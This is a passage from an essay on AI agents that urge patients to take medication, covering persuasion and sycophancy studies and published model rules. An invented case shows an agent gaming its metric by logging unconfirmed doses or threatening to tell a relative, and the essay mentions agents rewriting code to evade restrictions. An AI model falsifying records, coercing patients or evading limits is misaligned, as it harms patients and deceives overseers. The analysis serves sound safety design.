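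Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, cite a prediction that agents might order tests or adjust doses by themselves, but note that researchers have tested few networks of agents in healthcare so far. They warn that agents outside healthcare have taken shortcuts to reach a goal, such as rewriting code to get around restrictions, and that a medical agent might likewise act against a patient's welfare or autonomy.

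### How hard a model presses a reluctant patient

In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to play a robot that persuades an older patient to attend physiotherapy. The fictional patient gave the same four replies in every conversation, with increasingly strong reasons not to go. The team generated 14 conversations, varying the model's assigned personality and what it knew about the patient and the therapy.

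| The patient's reply | The model's response in the 14 conversations |
|---|---|
| Not in the mood | Never offered an alternative, and asked why in only two |
| Still not up for it | Strongly recommended going in four, offered an alternative in four |
| Pain in the knee | Usually suggested an adapted session, and strongly recommended one in three |
| Feels like flu | Stopped persuading in all 14 |

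The model was mostly restrained, but some of its arguments had no basis. It suggested physiotherapy would help the patient's knee, although it had no information about what was wrong with the knee. In three conversations it referred to the patient's progress in therapy, but the instructions included no information about any progress.

Vonschallen and colleagues think the model sometimes gave up too early. They cite physiotherapists and carers who recommend three attempts before accepting a refusal. That limit may be reasonable for an occasional therapy session, but for a tablet taken twice a day it would allow 42 attempts a week.

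In a second study, 27 Swiss adults rated five of the conversations. They found the model more persuasive when it was instructed to be expressive and assertive, and when it was given the patient's age and former job. A former job has little bearing on whether someone needs physiotherapy, so personal information can apparently make a message more persuasive without making the advice better. An agent with access to medical records would have far more personal information.

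The findings are weak evidence about current agents. The study used GPT-3.5, which was already very old when the study appeared. Vonschallen and colleagues repeated the prompts with two somewhat newer models and found similar wording, but this does not show that the models applied similar pressure. More importantly, nobody rewarded the model for getting the patient to attend, and the fictional patient had fixed replies and could not give in. An agent trained to increase attendance may push much harder than a model simply asked to persuade.

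### How easily a model gives way to a relative

In October 2026, *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues) found the opposite problem in newer models. The team used clinical guidelines to write 450 cases in which someone seeks advice for an elderly parent, a child or an animal. A second model played the caregiver for up to five turns. In some conversations the caregiver stated no preference, and in others the caregiver kept asking for an option that was worse according to the guidelines.

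The table shows how often the model's advice had become inappropriate by the fifth turn. It includes only cases in which the model first answered a neutral question with appropriate advice.

| Model | No stated preference | Caregiver prefers the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
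| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Much of the increase in inappropriate advice came after a single follow-up message. Claude Sonnet 5 gave such advice in 7.1% of cases on the first turn and had given it in 42.0% by the second. Practical objections were especially effective at eliciting it. When the caregiver also stressed that the recommended care was hard to manage, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 33.9% to 65.2%.

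These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because another model judged the answers. Two medical trainees checked 60 conversations. In a matched subset, they found that the caregiver's preference raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, compared with 46.7 according to the automatic judge. The caregivers were simulated and unusually persistent, so the test does not measure how often models give way to real families.

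In 112 of the elderly care cases, Mishra and colleagues compared a patient asking for the worse option with an adult child asking for it. Inappropriate advice rose by 35.4 points when the patient asked and 33.4 when the child did, a difference that chance could explain. The models rarely checked what the parent wanted. Even when their advice stayed appropriate throughout a conversation, they asked about the patient's wishes, or suggested finding out, only 17.5% of the time.

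Treating the two requests alike is a mistake, because the right to choose the worse option belongs to the competent patient, not to her son. Even when the patient makes the request, the model should not change its medical advice just because she dislikes it. A good doctor might say, "I still think you should take this, but it's your decision." The benchmark cannot fully separate recommending the worse option from permitting it, since it counts both as agreement.

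An extra instruction to put the patient's care first helped only partly. In the children's cases where a caregiver pressed for the worse option, it reduced Claude Sonnet 5's rate of inappropriate advice from 56.7% to 42.1%.

One agent could both press too hard and give way too easily, even though these faults may seem to call for opposite corrections. It could accept a son's view that his mother must have her sleeping tablet every night, then spend the evening persuading her to take it.

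### A patient who stops a drug because of tremor

This example and its numbers are invented. Ruth was prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder but has stopped taking it because her hands shake. Tremor is a common side effect of lithium, but a worsening tremor can also mean that the blood contains too much of the drug, in which case another tablet could be dangerous. A clinic's agent phones her every day and has four options.

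| What the agent does | Chance of a recorded dose | Chance that she swallows it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks why she stopped and tells the prescriber | 35% | 35% |
| Reminds her | 40% | 40% |
| Threatens to tell her daughter | 60% | 60% |
| Logs an unverified "yes" | 90% | 10% |

If the clinic scores the agent on recorded doses, the agent scores best by logging a "yes" that Ruth never clearly gave. Software that must choose between yes and no could learn to record "mm, well, you know" as a yes, without having to invent an answer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, and the natural response is to improve the measure.

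So the clinic starts counting a dose only when an ingestible sensor confirms it. False logging now scores 10%, and the threat scores highest, at 60%. The new measure removes the reward for a false record, but it still rewards anything that makes Ruth swallow the tablet, including fear. Measuring her health instead might not help. If lithium prevents relapses and the threat makes her take it, an agent scored on relapses would also have a reason to threaten her.

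The clinic could deduct points for threats. A 25-point penalty would lower the threat's score to 35%, below the reminder's. But another patient might fear her daughter's reaction so much that the threat works 80% of the time, and it would still score 55% after the penalty. A fixed penalty fails with the patients who are most easily frightened, so forbidding threats altogether is safer.

With threats and false logging both forbidden, the agent would still not choose the best option. Reminding Ruth scores 40% and asking her why scores 35%, so the agent would keep reminding her even though she may have lithium poisoning.

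Scoring the agent over a longer period could correct this. Suppose the agent asks Ruth why she misses doses, and after five days the prescriber lowers the dose and she starts taking 80% of her tablets. Over 30 days, she would take about 22 doses (5 × 0.35 + 25 × 0.8), compared with 12 if the agent sent daily reminders and 18 if it made daily threats. But the prescriber might instead tell her to stop lithium for good. She would then take fewer than two doses, the lowest total of the three, even though asking led to the right decision.

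### Rules for an agent that meets a refusal

A better score does not solve the problem, so some rules have to limit what the agent may do, regardless of how that affects the score. Five such rules seem to follow from the example and the earlier cases.

The agent should treat a refusal as information. It should ask Ruth once why she stopped, record the answer in her own words and offer to pass it to the prescriber. If she says it is none of the agent's business, the agent should record that she declined and gave no reason, and stop asking, because repeated questions would wear her down. With lithium, though, the prescriber needs to know that she has stopped, so Ruth and the clinic should decide in advance what happens if she does.

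That is why patients should agree on escalation in advance, as they could with ingestible sensors. The plan should also list which drugs matter. If Ruth freely asked the clinic to tell her daughter after three missed days, the agent can remind her of that arrangement without threatening her, provided she can still change her mind. But no plan covers everything. The woman with the hernia had presumably not agreed on what the agent should do if she hung up after a few words. An agent therefore needs a narrow default for apparent emergencies. If a single missed tablet counted as an emergency, the agent could routinely override the agreement.

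Patients should also know who will be told about a missed dose. For someone with dementia, the agent could repeat this in a sentence on each call. It should do so at the start, with something like "I send your daughter a weekly summary, as you asked, and you can change that", because "I'll have to tell your daughter" sounds like a threat after a refusal, even if it is true. Some people will lie about missed doses once they know who will be told, and the clinic should accept a less accurate record rather than hide this from them.

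Patients should be able to stop the monitoring without losing their medicine. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) cites studies in which older people liked some reminders but insisted on being able to turn them off, and wanted a say in what the system told their doctors. It is harder to know what to do when a patient who lives alone stops answering the phone, because she may be tired of the calls or she may have collapsed. CareCall tries again and then tells staff, which is the right response to unanswered calls. If she says "stop calling", the agent should stop and tell staff once that this was her choice.

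Only people who can be held accountable should compel a patient to accept treatment. An agent may report that a patient has missed ten doses and sounded confused, but it should not threaten her with hospitalization, decide that she lacks capacity or start the legal process. Having a human approve each step is not enough if the reviewer has no time to think. A nurse who receives 200 alerts a day and spends two minutes on each would need six hours and 40 minutes to read them.

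The agent can still learn within limits like these, as the software in REINFORCE did.

### How the rules compare with published guidance

In *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a design for agents that support someone over months or years. The design draws on about 40 earlier studies but has not been tested in a trial. Much of it agrees with the rules above. Users should be able to see the agent's reasoning and question or override its guidance, and the agent should step back as they become more confident. If a treatment that used to work stops working, the agent should reconsider its assumptions before blaming non-adherence. Lin and colleagues also argue that adherence figures are not enough to evaluate an agent, and recommend repeatedly asking users about their trust, competence and sense of autonomy.

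They leave more to the agent's judgement than the rules above do. In their example of a patient recovering from heart failure, the agent is more directive just after discharge and less so later. That seems sensible when it means more frequent check-ins, but it would be dangerous if the agent could also decide when to involve a relative. They use "transparency" mainly to mean explaining the agent's reasoning, which doesn't tell a patient who will learn about a missed dose.

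The companies that make the models also publish rules for them. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". A clinic's agent is designed with an agenda, which is to get the patient to take her medicine. OpenAI lets developers customise a model's behaviour within its platform rules, so whether the agent may pursue that agenda depends largely on how those rules apply to a health goal that the patient did not set.

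The October 2025 version also contains commitments about OpenAI's own consumer products, including that customisation should not override its more important principles. It encourages outside developers to follow these commitments but does not require them to, as long as they comply with OpenAI's usage policies. It notes that users can always turn to OpenAI's own products for a transparent experience, but that is little help to a patient who gets a call from her clinic's agent.

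Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses threats more directly. It allows businesses to restrict what Claude does for users but not to turn it against them, and it lists threats and false urgency as examples of manipulation that a business may not order. This rule refers to manipulation against users' interests, and a clinic might argue that frightening Ruth into taking lithium is in her interest. The constitution's general honesty rules should prevent this, since they tell Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument.

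Microsoft's draft code of conduct mainly aims to keep AI under human control. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. In Ruth's case, this rule would prohibit the false "yes", because the agent would have to report that it had not confirmed a dose.

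Human control does not protect Ruth from the threat, however. If the clinic's manager orders the agent to threaten patients and can switch it off at any time, the agent is fully under human control, but the control is the manager's and not Ruth's. Because rules about control protect people from an agent that disobeys, patients also need protection from one that obeys the wrong person.

The same gap appears when a relative uses the agent. If a son asks about his mother, rules about users' autonomy would apply to him rather than to her, and she may not know about the conversation. A health agent needs to identify both the patient and the person giving instructions.

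Published rules also describe how a company wants its models to behave, but the models don't always follow them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a "formal framework for model behavior", yet models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave in to caregivers in the tests by Mishra and colleagues. A clinic should test its own agent with patients who refuse and relatives who insist before letting it make calls.

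### People who are losing capacity

Rules that require agents to respect refusals could leave some people without help when they need it most. Imagine a retired teacher who agrees to daily reminder calls in January, when his memory is slightly worse than it was. By June he answers every call with "I've had them, thank you", while the tablets pile up in a drawer. He sounds competent each time. If he ends up in hospital, his daughter could reasonably ask why an agent that had spoken to him 150 times did nothing. Lin and colleagues warn that too much deference may leave such risks unaddressed.

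The objection is right about an agent that takes every answer at face value, but an agent that treats a refusal as information should also notice when the pattern changes. If the teacher starts asking what day it is, repeats himself within a minute or says he has taken tablets that he never collected from the pharmacy, the agent can report it. A program that phones every day may detect such changes sooner than a doctor who sees him twice a year. In January, while he can still decide, he could agree to a nurse's visit if there is a marked change.

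The nurse or doctor should then assess his capacity. Lin and colleagues suggest that an agent could track patterns in a person's decision-making capacity and adjust how much control it takes. Tracking these patterns could help a clinician decide when to visit. But if the agent can increase its own authority, it has an incentive to treat refusal as a sign of incapacity, especially if its score depends on doses taken. Ruth's refusal of lithium might look like the start of a relapse even if she is accurately describing a side effect.

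The rules above would still miss people who refuse the calls from the beginning and lose capacity later. A more intrusive agent would detect some of these cases in time. Doctors, neighbours or relatives may notice instead, but people who live alone may have nobody who does. Monitoring everyone who says no would catch more cases, but it would also override the refusals of many people who are able to decide.

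A trial could measure part of this trade-off by randomly assigning older people who accept the calls to either an agent that only reminds them or one that also tells a nurse about marked changes. Researchers could then compare hospital stays, false alarms and whether people felt free to refuse. The number of doses taken would be a poor measure on its own, because a nurse who discovers that the teacher no longer needs two of his tablets has helped him and lowered that number.
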